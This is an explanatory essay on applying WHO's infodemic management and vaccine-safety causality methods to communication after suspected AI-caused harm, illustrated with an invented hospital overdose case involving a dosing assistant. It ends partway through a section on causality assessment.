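# Using the WHO's infodemic management framework to communicate about suspected AI-caused harm

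## The WHO framework and the AI incidents it might serve

An infodemic is an overabundance of information, accurate or not, that accompanies an acute health event such as an outbreak. Infodemic management is the public health practice of systematically using evidence and risk assessment to reduce the harm an infodemic does. The World Health Organization (WHO) developed most of the method during the COVID-19 pandemic. The WHO advises health authorities to collect the questions and rumours in circulation, judge which ones could do damage, answer them with evidence, and speak through people the audience already trusts.

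Anyone who has to speak publicly about a harm that an AI system may have caused can expect a similar flood of claims, often before anyone knows whether the system was at fault. WHO did not design its method for that situation, but parts of it still apply. The most applicable parts come from WHO's work on vaccine safety rather than its work on outbreaks.

An infodemic need not consist mainly of falsehoods. As defined in WHO and UNICEF's *How to build an infodemic insights report in six steps* (2023), a manual for people new to the task, it also takes in people's questions, their worries and "information voids", meaning questions for which people seek credible information and find none. The claims themselves need sorting. A rumour is a circulating claim that nobody has verified, and it may turn out true or false. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent of those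 who spread it. Disinformation is false information that somebody spreads in order to deceive. Rubinelli, Purnat and colleagues (2022), in *WHO competency framework for health authorities and institutions to manage infodemics*, use misinformation more narrowly, for cases where the person passing it on believes it. That is hard to apply on the first day of a crisis, when nobody can say what a stranger on social media believed, so the broader sense is more practical. (The word infodemic has critics of its own, partly because it treats talk as a disease.)

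### The consultation of April 2020

WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, warned on 15 February 2020 that an infodemic was accompanying the new coronavirus. Eysenbach (2020), in *How to Fight an Infodemic*, traces the older term "infodemiology", the study of how health information and misinformation spread, to an editorial he wrote in 2002. WHO lacked a plan for managing the infodemic and decided to ask for one publicly.

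On 7 and 8 April 2020 its Information Network for Epidemics, known as EPI-WIN, held an online consultation. Tangcharoensathien, Calleja and colleagues (2020), in *Framework for Managing the COVID-19 Infodemic*, report that 1,483 people from 111 countries and territories registered, and that 1,375 joined on the first day and 1,169 on the second. Speakers gave 19 talks over Zoom while participants typed suggestions into Slido, a polling tool that stayed open until noon on 9 April. The WHO team then merged similar proposals. In choosing what to carry forward it looked at how often an idea came up and how many likes and replies it drew, and added its own reading of the content. The 594 ideas became 50 proposed actions in five areas:

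| Area | Share of ideas |
|---|---|
| Scanning and verifying evidence | 18% |
| Explaining the science | 20% |
| Amplifying the reach of messages | 44% |
| Measuring the infodemic and assessing its trends and effects | 12% |
| Coordination and governance | 6% |

These percentages record what people suggested over two days and don't measure what works. Nearly a third of those who registered came from universities and research, and only 9% came from public health authorities or government, so the people who would have to carry out the actions were a small minority at the online event.

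The 44% is still worth a second look, because nobody can amplify a message that does not exist yet, and spreading the facts is a poor plan when they are unclear. By April 2020 health authorities had a message. Scientists had identified the virus, and officials could tell people how to protect themselves, though some of that advice later changed. Even then, Eysenbach cautioned that "facts" in the early phase of a pandemic are better described as the best evidence at the time, and he pointed to the shifting advice on masks and on the drug hydroxychloroquine.

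In the first hours of an AI incident, there may be no best evidence to share, only a harm and a suspicion about its cause. A precaution ("check every dose by hand") might deserve a wide audience, but an explanation would be a guess, and amplifying a guess adds to the infodemic. The first of the six policy implications that Tangcharoensathien and colleagues draw is that messages must be based on science and evidence. They put evidence before reach, although the crowd was more enthusiastic about reach.

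AI incidents may differ most from pandemics in coordination, at the bottom of the table. In a pandemic, a health ministry can at least try to get hospitals, laboratories and broadcasters to give the same account. Two companies that sell competing AI models have commercial reasons to prefer different accounts of the same accident, and by default no ministry has authority over them.

### From a list of ideas to a manual

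WHO built on the consultation with a conference, which EPI-WIN organised between June and October 2020 to set a research agenda. On 20 September 2021 WHO released a competency framework, developed with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), that describes the tasks and skills infodemic work requires. Rubinelli and colleagues, who describe the framework's development, interviewed about two dozen academics and practitioners for it. One interviewee warned that people will fill any information vacuum with speculation. Another said that institutions have to admit when they have no data. Both remarks apply almost unchanged to AI incidents.

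The manual followed in 2023, jointly with UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency. It sets out six steps:

1. Choose the question that the analysis should help to answer.
2. Select data sources and plan how to analyse each one.
3. Analyse the sources together.
4. Develop strategies and recommendations.
5. Write an infodemic insights report.
6. Send the report to those who can act on it, and track what they do.

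An infodemic insights report is a quick synthesis of what people are asking and believing, what that means for the emergency response, and what the response team should do about it. Its unit of analysis is the narrative, a story that links separate pieces of information and gives them meaning. For example, the narrative "they knew and they hid it" can include many individual claims, such as "the vaccine made my neighbour ill", and some of those claims may be true. Analysts rate each narrative for the risk it poses.

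The WHO framework is intended for people who are just starting out and have limited money and staff. WHO and UNICEF concede that full-time infodemic managers are rare and that the work usually falls to people with other jobs. A hospital press office is in much the same position when something goes wrong.

They also caution that such a report does not replace the slower work of measuring a disease and its effects. The same limit applies to AI. The six steps can help a hospital learn what staff, patients and journalists believe about an accident, but not which software was responsible. A team that confuses the two tasks will assume that the most widely believed explanation is the most probable one.

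WHO and UNICEF consider the process suitable for a large range of health and development topics. Their topic guides cover polio, seasonal influenza vaccination, children who have received no vaccines, vaccine safety events and mass gatherings, but not AI. Applying the method to AI harm is therefore an extrapolation that has to be justified by argument rather than by WHO's authority. The manual's licence allows anyone to adapt it for non-commercial purposes, provided they do not suggest that WHO endorses a particular organisation or product.

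People also shouldn't count on WHO to run the exercise for them. After the World Health Assembly of May 2026, Think Global Health reported that WHO had cut its 2026–27 budget by 21%, to $4.2 billion, was still short by nearly $1 billion, and had gone from 67 headquarters departments to 36. WHO had earlier projected that its staff of 9,401 in January 2025 would shrink by 2,371 by the end of June 2026, according to The Independent (Uganda)'s *WHO to lose nearly 2,400 jobs by mid-2026* (2025).

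The main cause was the departure of the United States, which had supplied 18% of WHO's funding, according to The New Arab's *WHO to shed over 2,000 jobs by mid-2026, document shows* (2025). The United States completed its withdrawal in January 2026 and has also recalled all its personnel working with WHO, according to AABB's *US Completes Withdrawal From WHO* (2026). This directly affects infodemic work because the CDC had been WHO's partner on the competency framework.

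WHO's membership has become slightly unclear. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* reports that the Assembly agreed to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if some $280 million in dues stays unpaid. This is an odd step to take against a country that has left. Argentina has also given notice of withdrawal. The Assembly took note and decided that no further action was desirable for now, according to WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*.

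In September, Tedros denied that WHO was in crisis and said there would be no new wave of cuts (RIA Novosti, *В ВОЗ заявили, что новой волны сокращений бюджета не будет*, 2026). EPI-WIN still exists, and WHO (2026) listed one of its webinars, on influenza and COVID-19, for 28 October. One webinar is weak evidence of a programme's condition, and the budget and staff figures cover WHO as a whole, so this evidence doesn't show whether infodemic work has collapsed or recovered.

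### Why vaccine safety is the closer model

Outbreak guidance assumes there is a disease. Doctors may not yet know how it spreads, but they have sick patients with something in common, and usually nobody suspects the health ministry of causing the illness. When someone dies after receiving advice from an AI system, however, the system may have had nothing to do with the death, and the organisations that know the system best have a stake in whether it did. Vaccination programmes have dealt with this kind of problem for many years.

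WHO calls any harm that follows a vaccination an adverse event following immunization (AEFI), whether or not the vaccine caused it. *Causality assessment of an adverse event following immunization (AEFI)* (2019) states that the event "does not necessarily have a causal relationship with the usage of the vaccine". Because the term means only that the harm came after the vaccination, a ministry can register, announce and investigate a case without admitting or denying fault.

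Investigators later classify the cause using a separate set of terms. An AEFI may result from the inherent properties of the vaccine, a quality defect in the product as the manufacturer supplied it, an error in handling, prescribing or giving it, or anxiety about the injection. It may also be coincidental, meaning that something else caused it.

Most of these have rough counterparts in AI. A model may be prone to a certain kind of mistake, or one faulty update may have introduced it. The organisation using the model may have connected it badly to its other software, or a member of staff may have misread a correct answer. The patient may have been dying already. Anxiety, though, has no obvious counterpart in a dosing error. Such a list is useful because "the AI did it" and "the AI did not do it" are both too coarse. Several of these explanations involve an AI system without putting the company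 that built the model at fault.

WHO gives examples of both kinds of error. In 1998 the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield came into use in the United States after researchers had detected no statistically significant serious adverse effects in trials. Some vaccinated infants then developed intussusception, a form of bowel obstruction, and at first it was unclear whether the vaccine was responsible. Investigators found that healthy infants under 12 months who had received it were at higher risk, and on 22 October 1999 the government's advisory committee voted to stop recommending it. The first reports were rumours in the sense that they were unverified, but an official who dismissed them for that reason would have been wrong about the vaccine.

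The vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, by contrast, did not cause the autism it was blamed for. WHO cites the episode as one where a slow or weak response to an allegation can lower vaccination rates long after the allegation has been disproved. Responders therefore need to act quickly without prejudging the cause, and a neutral name for the event makes both easier.

In loose everyday use, an AI incident is any event in which people connect an AI system with a harm, on good evidence or bad. A suspected AI-caused harm is a harm that followed the use of an AI system and whose cause nobody has established. The second term is more exact, but it is less neutral than WHO's "adverse event following immunization" (AEFI), because "suspected" suggests blame and "following" does not. In a public notice, "a harm following the use of an AI tool" would be closer to WHO's neutral wording.

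An appendix on vaccine safety events in the 2023 manual combines WHO's two bodies of guidance. In it, WHO and UNICEF advise the people who track rumours to agree with the immunization programme manager on when and how to share their findings. This is meant to coordinate their reports with the AEFI investigation, which runs at the same time, and with the causality assessment, the structured judgement of whether the product caused the harm.

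The analogy has weaknesses. Vaccines mostly go to healthy people, so a sudden illness stands out. Hospital patients are already ill, so a death among them has more possible explanations. Vaccine safety also has supporting institutions. WHO wants an independent committee to judge causality, in close contact with the national regulator. After an AI incident, competing companies may hold the relevant records, and whether anyone can compel them to share those records depends on local law.

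### Three overdoses

An invented case shows how quickly these difficulties build up. A hospital group uses a dosing assistant, a program that suggests drug doses to clinicians. The assistant passes each request to one of two AI models, made by rival companies A and B. A and B are usually called the developers, and the hospital group, which puts the models to use, is called the deployer. Within 36 hours, three patients receive ten times the correct dose, and one dies. A nurse's post blaming A's model gets 2 million views.

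At this stage the hospital knows that three overdoses took place and that a patient is dead. Suppose it does not yet know which model answered the three requests, or whether the model's answer was wrong or a decimal point was misplaced after the model answered. The overdose probably caused the death, but the hospital has not confirmed this either.

The nurse's post is a rumour in the strict sense, and it may be right. If B's model handled all three requests, the post was misinformation, although the nurse wrote it in good faith. If a salesperson at B sees from the logs that B's model was involved and shares the post anyway, the salesperson is spreading disinformation. Readers can't tell from the post alone which of these it is, because the wording is the same in each case.

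Meanwhile, there is an information void around questions that have little to do with blame. Patients in the group's other wards are already asking whether the assistant set their dose this morning, and pharmacists at hospitals that use A's or B's model are asking whether to switch it off. The nurse's account is the only detailed one in circulation.

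## Collecting rumours and deciding which ones need a public response

The hospital's press office can't and shouldn't answer every claim about the overdoses. Some will fade by evening on their own, but others could lead a patient to refuse insulin. The manual's first three steps help a small team tell these apart, and an older WHO procedure for vaccine scares helps the team decide whether to respond publicly.

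### Starting with a question

WHO and UNICEF tell analysts to begin by asking colleagues which behaviours worry them, and to turn those worries into questions that data can answer. Colleagues may need some coaching, because people tend to describe a problem instead of asking a question. A usable question specifies a population, concerns something that has changed, and has an answer the response team could act on. One of their examples is what worries pregnant women about Zika. Their example of a bad question is how many pieces of misinformation there are about bananas causing COVID-19.

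The hospital would do well to ask which patients are refusing or delaying medicines because of the overdoses, and what those patients need to know, because ward staff could act on the answers the same day. Those questions are more useful than "What are people saying about our AI?"

WHO and UNICEF also rule out questions about the organisation's own reputation, which they leave to its external communications team. This advice is much harder to follow for a hospital that expects a lawsuit, or a company accused of causing harm with its model, than for a vaccination programme in normal times.

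### Choosing the sources

For the second step, WHO and UNICEF recommend using more than five regularly recurring sources, at least three of which cover the population in question. They prefer data that somebody already collects. This includes records of what people say, such as hotline logs, press enquiries and search trends, and of what they do, such as their use of medicines and health services. A hospital has plenty of data on what people do, since its charts show who refused a dose.

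No source has to be representative, but the team should know its faults. Many tools miss people who read without posting, for example, and some fail to flag bots. An AI incident calls for some sources that a health ministry would rarely use:

| Source | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User reports | Harm or odd behaviour that no one has investigated | Users often don't know which model they were using |
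| Support tickets | Customers' questions, often before the press asks them | The developer or deployer holds them and can choose what to share |
| Developer forums | Technical users comparing strange outputs | Confident guesses, and rivals' staff can post under false names |
| Incident databases | Earlier reports of similar failures | Many entries rest on press coverage |
| Markets | Where traders expect the blame to fall | Prices move for other reasons, and some people spread rumours to move them |
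| Chatbots' answers | What people hear when they ask an AI system about the event | Answers vary with the wording, the day and the attempt |

Support tickets are probably the most useful of these. WHO and UNICEF, in their worked example of a hotline log, have the analyst look for topics on which operators have no prepared response and for calls they passed to an expert. A software company can do the same with its help desk tickets. Forty tickets about one question that has no stock reply are a good sign of an information void.

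The manual's 2023 list of sources doesn't include chatbots. A patient who asks a chatbot whether the dosing assistant is safe does so in private, so a team that monitors only social media won't learn what answer the patient got.

Sampling chatbots' answers takes little effort. The team writes perhaps ten questions in the words that patients and pharmacists use, and puts each to several chatbots several times, with web search on and off. It saves the date, the model's name, the full answer and any pages cited, and repeats this on a schedule. Then it sorts the answers, as it would hotline calls, by the company named as responsible, the degree of certainty expressed, and the advice given to the patient.

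Suppose 60% of the answers blame A's model, and all of those cite one news article that relied on the nurse's post. The team then knows that a single article is shaping what people hear, and which newsroom to call. The answers provide no evidence about the overdoses themselves, and a chatbot's account of its own conduct can't replace the logs. Someone also still has to ask patients whether they believe the answers, since the sample doesn't prove that they do.

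WHO and UNICEF place more confidence in a conclusion when several reputable sources support it. They give the example of a survey, a poll and Instagram comments that all point to parents worrying less about measles than about polio. But sources that copy each other can look like independent support. After an AI incident, forum users may quote a nurse, a newspaper may quote the forum, a database may include the newspaper's story and a chatbot may summarise all three. This repetition is evidence that the claim is spreading, but all four sources rely on one nurse's account.

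### Rating the narratives

In step 3, the team first analyses each source separately. It notes people's questions and concerns, information voids, narratives, any false claims and any changes in behaviour, and sums up the theme in a sentence or two. It then compares the sources and gives each combined theme a risk level.

A theme's risk rating can change when analysts combine findings from several sources. In an example from WHO and UNICEF about mpox, analysts rate discussion of home remedies in one online LGBTQ+ community as a moderate risk. They then find the same theme in press coverage, popular YouTube videos, calls to a health hotline and a report on six listening sessions, and rate the combined theme as a high risk.

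The rating rests on a matrix that each team adapts before it starts:

| Criterion | Low risk | Moderate risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the population | None | Some | Strong |
| Circulation | Not widespread | Some, with modest amplification or local adaptation | Widespread, with amplification or adaptation in several communities |
| Emotion, questions and confusion | Little | Some | A lot |
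| Harm to health behaviour | No evidence | Anecdotal evidence | Systematic evidence |

Another category covers positive narratives, which encourage healthy behaviour or trust in the health system. None of the matrix's rows covers whether a narrative is true. In WHO and UNICEF's example of a high-risk narrative, a scientific paper confirms that flu vaccines can affect menstrual cycles. That accurate finding leads to fears about fertility, and very few pregnant women get vaccinated.

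Three further terms describe how a narrative moves. Spread is how widely it appears across communities, platforms and data sources. Velocity is how fast it travels through them. Direction of change is whether it is emerging, persistent, re-emerging or declining. A team can't give a direction in its first report because it has no earlier findings to compare.

Anyone who starts monitoring rumours only after a death has no baseline to compare them with. WHO's *Infodemic Management*, a benchmark for national preparedness, calls for countries to identify routine data sources, along with policies on privacy and data sharing, before an emergency. A hospital that has done none of this can at least search the same sources at fixed times, using the first search as a crude baseline for the second.

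WHO and UNICEF want people, rather than software, to make these judgements. They sharply criticise automated sentiment scores in particular, because these misread sarcasm and can lead managers to think their job is to raise the percentage of positive messages. They also advise building themes from the evidence instead of fitting it into categories chosen beforehand. For example, if a hospital sorts every message into "model error" or "staff error", a patient's question such as "did it set my dose this morning?" fits neither category.

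### Why volume misleads

WHO and UNICEF advise against ranking rumours by the number of posts. A false claim that refugees are ineligible for a vaccine may circulate only among refugees and still keep many of them from getting vaccinated. During the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016, by contrast, social media users in Europe and North America talked a great deal about Ebola, although it was very unlikely to spread there. Their fear needed correcting too, but the number of posts did not reflect the threat Ebola posed to them.

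Volume also depends on whether one counts articles or interactions. The Africa Infodemic Response Alliance (AIRA), a WHO-hosted network, monitored online content across Africa in January and February 2026. According to its *Infodemic Insights Report* (2026), mpox led in articles, with 1,062 to HIV's 1,023, but HIV had far more interactions, with 66,500 to mpox's 24,400.

The most alarming item in that report is a rumour that someone is stealing or shrinking men's genitals. In October 2025 WHO's team in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) linked the rumour to the lynching and burning of health workers. It resurfaced in January 2026 in the city of Kindu, where the violence killed at least one person, and later reached two more provinces. AIRA says the rumour returns whenever a new video, testimony or accusation appears. A team that stopped tracking it when posts declined in one province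 would have been unprepared when it reached the next.

### Listening during the Ebola outbreak of 2026

The DRC's outbreak of Ebola caused by the Bundibugyo virus is the best recent example of the method in use. WHO received an alert about a deadly illness in Mongbwalu, in Ituri province, on 5 May 2026, and a laboratory confirmed the virus on 15 May. *Ebola Business* (2026), a briefing by Insecurity Insight, which tracks threats to aid work, covers social media from 14 to 18 May. It misses the first nine days after the alert, when the illness had no confirmed cause and the situation most resembled an AI incident.

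The title refers to the belief that people were exaggerating or exploiting the outbreak for money. AIRA (2026) reported this belief in "some conversations" in its summary for 1–15 May. For the second half of the month, AIRA (2026) called the belief highly visible and found it in Kenya and Nigeria as well as the DRC. Two reports were enough to show that it was becoming more visible.

For Insecurity Insight's *There is no Ebola in the Congo* (2026), analysts checked 2,607 posts by hand for relevance and downloaded 1,724 comments on the 53 posts that drew high engagement. A month later, Insecurity Insight's *What Evidence That These Statistics Are Not Lies?* (2026) reported that about 82% of posts were on X, while about 77% of the comments it analysed were on Facebook. Anyone monitoring only X would have missed most of these comments.

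GeoPoll's *DRC Ebola Knowledge, Attitudes and Practices Survey* (2026) had reached 1,497 people across all 26 provinces by 17 August. Although 28.1% believed the virus came from a laboratory, 88.3% would accept a trained burial team. Resistance to safe burials had featured prominently in AIRA's report for late May, but the two findings don't contradict each other, since the survey came later, covered the whole country and was in French. Still, the difference is a good reason to ask people directly before concluding that "everyone" is refusing something.

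Community Engagement Hub's *Community Feedback Data Analysis Guide (MVB Response)* (2026) gave field teams their own instructions. They pool feedback from home visits, a hotline, radio programmes and social media in one database, remove duplicates, and sort the entries into rumours, questions, suggestions, thanks and sensitive complaints. They also look for differences by age, gender and place. The guide then tells analysts to check whether late ambulances were linked to violence, such as the burning of tents in Rwampara, and to press the logistics team to be quicker. An AI company would be most likely to skip this last step, but the complaint might be about the service, in which case a better message won't help.

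Sriram Shamasunder takes this criticism further in allAfrica's *Ebola Outbreak* (2026). After a crowd burned down a treatment tent in Mongbwalu, he writes, the international response was more education and correction of misinformation, which assumed that people didn't understand Ebola. He attributes the distrust to history, including colonial medicine that kept people healthy enough to extract resources. Recording that distrust in a rumour log can't repair it. Patients may suspect the hospital group of a cover-up because they remember an earlier one.

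### Information voids and the rumour formula

An official statement can leave an information void if it doesn't answer the questions people are asking. When mpox cases were rising in Madagascar, officials published figures while people were asking where to seek care, when to isolate and who would get the vaccine. AIRA recommended moving from "numbers communication" to "action communication". A hospital makes the same mistake if it announces that it is investigating and has called the regulator, but patients still don't know who checked that morning's dose.

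There is a well-known formula for why such questions breed rumours. In *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed that the amount of rumour in circulation varies with the importance of the subject multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence:

R ~ i × a

They multiplied importance by ambiguity instead of adding them because they thought a rumour needed both. If a subject doesn't matter to people, or if the facts are plain, the product is zero and there should be no rumour. The formula has no units, so it can't give a meaningful numerical score, but it helps identify what a responder can change. The hospital can't make a possible overdose matter less to a patient, but a pharmacist can remove most of the ambiguity in a minute by checking the chart at the bedside.

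The evidence for the formula is mixed. Allport and Postman drew on wartime rumours and did not test the multiplication. In a field experiment that Stanley Schachter and Harvey Burdick published in 1955, the head of a girls' school removed pupils from some classes without explanation. Rumours spread more among the remaining pupils in those classes than in the others, which supports the general idea. But when the psychologist Ralph Rosnow reviewed the research in 1991, he found that rumours were linked more strongly to anxiety than to uncertainty, and that importance had proved hard to define and measure. The formula is a reasonable way to decide which void to fill first, but a poor way to predict how far a particular rumour will travel.

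### Deciding whether to speak at all

The matrix helps a team choose which narratives to address. It doesn't settle whether the event itself calls for a public statement. A better tool for that is WHO's *How to ensure a context-specific response to events that may erode trust* (2017), which its European office published for vaccination programmes. It has four steps:

1. Identify the type of event: a harm after vaccination, a change in the vaccination programme, or a public debate.
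2. Find out what happened, where, how serious it is and what may have caused it.
3. Judge its likely effect on trust in the health authorities as low, medium or high.
4. Choose the response that goes with that level.

One infant with a rash after a vaccination is a low-impact event, which calls for routine communication and close monitoring of public debate. If reports of rashes increase and people start to discuss them on social media, the impact is medium. Officials then gather facts, engage spokespersons and prepare messages. They share these messages with allies whom journalists might call, but don't yet address the wider public. If many infants have rashes and the press is hostile, the impact is high, and the authorities should respond immediately, including in public.

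WHO lists factors that normally raise the impact:

- uncertainty
- fear and other emotions
- a new vaccine
- a mass vaccination campaign
- extensive media attention
- children or pregnant women among those affected
- a credible story from a credible source
- a resemblance to past events that caused a crisis

Most of these carry over easily to AI. A newly released model resembles a new vaccine, and an update that reaches every customer overnight resembles a mass vaccination campaign. A nurse is a very credible source on what happened in her ward, but a less credible one on which company's software answered the request.

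WHO's procedure is meant to manage a dilemma. Informing the public early may stop the situation from escalating, but saying too much about something minor or unrelated to vaccines causes needless worry and damages confidence. In the hospital's case, that worry could injure people. Patients might refuse drugs they need, and wards that abandon the assistant in a hurry would go back to calculating doses by hand, which also leads to errors.

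The procedure isn't exact, because seriousness appears in the lists for both medium and high impact, and WHO doesn't specify how many factors make an event high impact. Before the nurse posted anything, the overdoses were serious, unexplained, dramatic and part of a cluster, all of which point to high impact. They also had no press coverage yet, which points to medium. WHO bases its guidance on research in psychology and on countries' experience, but reports no trial of the three levels.

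Two details of the procedure deserve more attention from AI companies. First, it rates a serious reaction in another country as low-impact if the vaccine is not used at home. That exemption will seldom apply to AI models, because hospitals in many countries may be using the same model at the same time. Second, it treats the suspension of a vaccine as an event in its own right, usually of high impact. If the hospital switches off the assistant, staff on every ward will notice within the hour, so the hospital can't keep quiet about it.

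### Four rumours from the hospital

By the time the nurse's post has 2 million views, the event is plainly high-impact and the hospital has to speak. The matrix can now help it decide what to speak about. Suppose its team has searched its sources twice, twelve hours apart, and found four rumours (the figures are invented, like the rest of the case):

| Rumour | Spread | Velocity and direction | Effect on care | Risk | Response |
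|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A's model caused the overdoses" | 2 million views, national press | Fast at first, now persistent | A few pharmacists elsewhere ask whether to switch off their own tools | Moderate | State publicly what the hospital knows, and that it has not identified the model |
| "The assistant is still setting doses, so refuse your medicine" | 40 messages among patients on two wards | Doubled in twelve hours, emerging | Charts show 11 refusals, some of them of insulin | High | Find out at once whether the assistant is on, then tell each patient in person who checks the doses |
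| "B's model is safe, so switch to it tonight" | One pharmacists' forum | Slow, emerging | Two hospitals are preparing to switch | High | Ring both hospitals, and post on the forum that nobody has cleared either model |
| "B invented the story to hurt A" | 400,000 views of one video | Slowing, declining | None found | Low | Record it and leave it alone |

The ward rumour most deserves the next hour of staff time, although it has the smallest audience. It may also be partly true. If the assistant is still running, the patients are partly right, and the remedy is to check or stop the tool before anyone writes a message.

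Two of the ratings are debatable. The rumour about B's model has reached only one forum, so on a strict reading it is moderate. It is rated high here because B's model may have produced the overdoses, and a hurried switch could repeat them. The nurse's claim meets most of the criteria for high risk, and falls short only because the evidence of harm to care is anecdotal. A team should agree beforehand on how to rate narratives that fall between levels, so that the most forceful person in the room doesn't decide for everyone.

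None of these ratings depends on who is to blame. That is useful on the first day, when nobody knows.

### Leaks and screenshots

WHO's advice for medium-impact events amounts to "prepare but do not announce". This works while officials have some control over when the public finds out, but with AI systems they often have very little. Any user can photograph a screen and share the picture. Developers may notice that a model's answers have changed before its maker explains why. People who hear of a failure can also try to reproduce it, which nobody can do with a vaccine reaction.

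Preparing a response can also cause leaks, because WHO advises sharing draft messages with allies. Here the allies would include A and B, each of which has a motive to publish the sentence that suits it. Fake screenshots add to the problem because they are easy to make and hard to disprove. A model may answer the same request differently the next time, so failing to reproduce an answer that recommended an overdose doesn't show that the screenshot was forged.

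Different accounts can do damage even when no one is lying. In early 2026, headlines about a hepatitis B vaccine trial in Guinea-Bissau used the words "suspension", "review" and sometimes "cancellation". According to AIRA, the different terms could look contradictory and feed distrust. The hospital could easily say "paused" while A says "rolled back" and B says "unaffected" on the same afternoon.

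The rule still makes sense for small matters. If a pharmacist catches one strange dose before it reaches a patient, the hospital doesn't need to issue a press release. For anything more serious, the hospital should draft every internal note as if it will be public within the hour, and have a holding statement ready from the start. It should also agree beforehand on what will trigger publication, such as a journalist's call or a second confirmed case, so that it isn't still debating whether to publish while screenshots spread.

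People who may be in danger should never have to wait for that trigger. WHO's rule applies to the "wider public audience", so the hospital can warn its own wards and other users of the assistant immediately. The warning will probably leak, but the hospital should send it anyway, because a fourth overdose would be far worse than a few hours of awkward publicity.

### The ethics of listening to critics

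Collecting what people say about an emergency can look like spying on them. In April 2025, WHO launched ethical guidance on social listening, its term for collecting and analysing people's questions, concerns and claims online and offline. The announcement, in HIFA's *Launch of Social listening in infodemic management for public health emergencies* (2025), lists the main risks as breaches of privacy, misuse of data, harm to vulnerable groups and loss of trust in health institutions. The guidance is for governments, organisations and individuals, and applies before, during and after a public health emergency.

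Some of its principles appear in a commentary by Zurich ethicists and WHO staff. The University of Zurich's summary, *New publication in BMJ Public Health*, lists among them openness about what data the listeners collect and how they use it, a say for affected communities, attention to unequal vulnerability, and human oversight of AI-based analysis. The commentary argues on practical as well as moral grounds, since people who take listening for surveillance may trust the authorities less and stop following their advice.

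The guidance also includes epistemic justice. *The WHO Pandemic Agreement's Missing Epistemic Architectures* (Ho and Caals, 2025) explains this partly as not discounting someone's word because of prejudice about who they are. It cites contact tracing in New South Wales in 2021, where officials wrongly assumed that some people did not know how they had caught COVID-19. In an AI incident, a night nurse's report of the number on a screen could be discounted in a similar way if the company's engineers, who sound more expert, say the screen can't have shown it.

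There is little evidence about which safeguards work. *Ethical Considerations in Infodemic Management* (2024), a review that informed WHO's expert group, covered 103 publications and classified 45 as theoretical and only five as experimental studies.

A company that monitors its own critics raises a harder problem than a ministry listening to the public. Ministries can do harm too, since governments have police, and some people in the DRC plainly thought their officials were profiting from Ebola. But a ministry can at least separate whether people are avoiding treatment from whether they like the ministry. For a company, a critic is a commercial threat whether or not she is right, and the same report can serve both patient safety and the legal department. Social listening software makes this dual use easier because, as Ho and Caals note, it was originally developed for marketing.

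The company also has data that a ministry normally wouldn't. It may be able to match a public complaint to a customer's account and read what the customer typed. It can close the account or threaten to sue. The hospital has a different power over the nurse, because it employs her.

WHO's definitions may not rule out a company using social listening to monitor its critics. *Social Listening and its Issues* argues that WHO restricts social listening to public health purposes without making clear which purposes it excludes. A company could describe almost any such monitoring as protecting users from misinformation.

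The listening team should record claims without the names of the people who make them. WHO and UNICEF recommend blurring usernames in screenshots, or paraphrasing posts so that nobody can trace them to their authors. The team should have no access to customer accounts and should not report to the lawyers or the sales department. It should publish a short description of what it collects and when it deletes the data. The Community Engagement Hub sends complaints about corruption and sexual exploitation through secure channels to specialists, and a hospital could do the same with reports from staff that a manager ignored a warning.

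When a nurse's post has 2 million views, it is too late to hide her identity, but it may still be possible to hide the identities of colleagues who replied "same thing on my ward". Their replies may be the most valuable entries in the log, and the colleagues will stop replying if the first person to contact them is from human resources.

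## Finding out whether AI caused the harm

The colleague who replied "same thing on my ward" may have seen a fourth overdose, or a correct dose that looked odd. A pharmacist can check the chart without first having to believe her. Vaccine safety staff call a report like hers a signal. WHO defines a signal as information, from one or more sources, that suggests a new and potentially causal link between a product and an event, and that seems likely enough to justify checking. The nurse's post easily meets this definition, but meeting it doesn't make the post more likely to be true.

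### How WHO checks a rumour with a government

WHO and states check reports of outbreaks under the International Health Regulations (IHR), which require states to report health events to WHO and answer its requests for verification. States amended these binding rules in 2024, and the amendments took effect for most states on 19 September 2025, though the United States rejected them. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the full text, including three articles that deal with unofficial reports.

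Article 9 lets WHO use reports that did not come through official notification or consultation, such as a newspaper story or a doctor's email. Before acting on one, WHO must consult the state where the event is supposedly happening and try to verify the report with it. WHO may keep its source confidential only where it can justify doing so, which means a whistleblower has no automatic right to anonymity.

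Under Article 10, if the event might amount to an international emergency, WHO must ask the state to verify it. The state then has 24 hours to reply or at least acknowledge the request, and to provide whatever public health information it has about the event's status. This deadline is realistic because the state doesn't have to explain the cause by then. A ministry can often count its known cases within a day, even if it needs months to find out what caused them.

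WHO must also offer to help assess the danger. If the state declines and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other states, while taking the declining state's views into account. The older text used "may" instead of "should." The change strengthens the expectation that WHO will share, but WHO still decides whether the risk is large enough.

Article 11 separately covers when WHO may tell the public. WHO sends information to governments in confidence, and it withholds much of what a state has reported about itself until, for example, WHO declares an emergency or confirms international spread. Once WHO has released such information to governments, it may also publish it if other information about the event is already public, for example through a leak, and people need an authoritative, independent account.

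No international body can send company A a request like this because of a nurse's post, but the hospital group could write a small version into its contracts. Each developer would have to acknowledge a query within 24 hours, say whether its model had answered the requests in question, and preserve the relevant logs. The contract would also specify what the hospital may tell other hospitals and the public if a developer doesn't answer. For example, the hospital could say "We asked both companies on Tuesday morning, and one has replied," which is factual and doesn't depend on a theory about the cause. The hospital group should negotiate these terms before anything goes wrong, because after a death the lawyers on both sides will advise against agreeing to them.

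### "Can it?" and "Did it?"

Once verification has established that something happened, causality assessment is used to work out why. WHO divides it into two questions. The first, "Can it?", is whether a vaccine can cause a certain kind of harm, which takes studies of whole populations to answer. The second, "Did it?", is whether the vaccine caused the harm to a particular person. WHO warns that assessment usually won't prove or disprove the link in an individual case, and that a reviewer can often only say how well the evidence fits a causal link.

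Reviewers first check that the case is eligible, which requires a completed investigation, all the details, a valid diagnosis and a list of the vaccines and medicines the patient had received. They then write a causality question in the fixed form "Has this vaccine caused this event?" They assess one vaccine and one diagnosis at a time and may not judge a cluster as a group.

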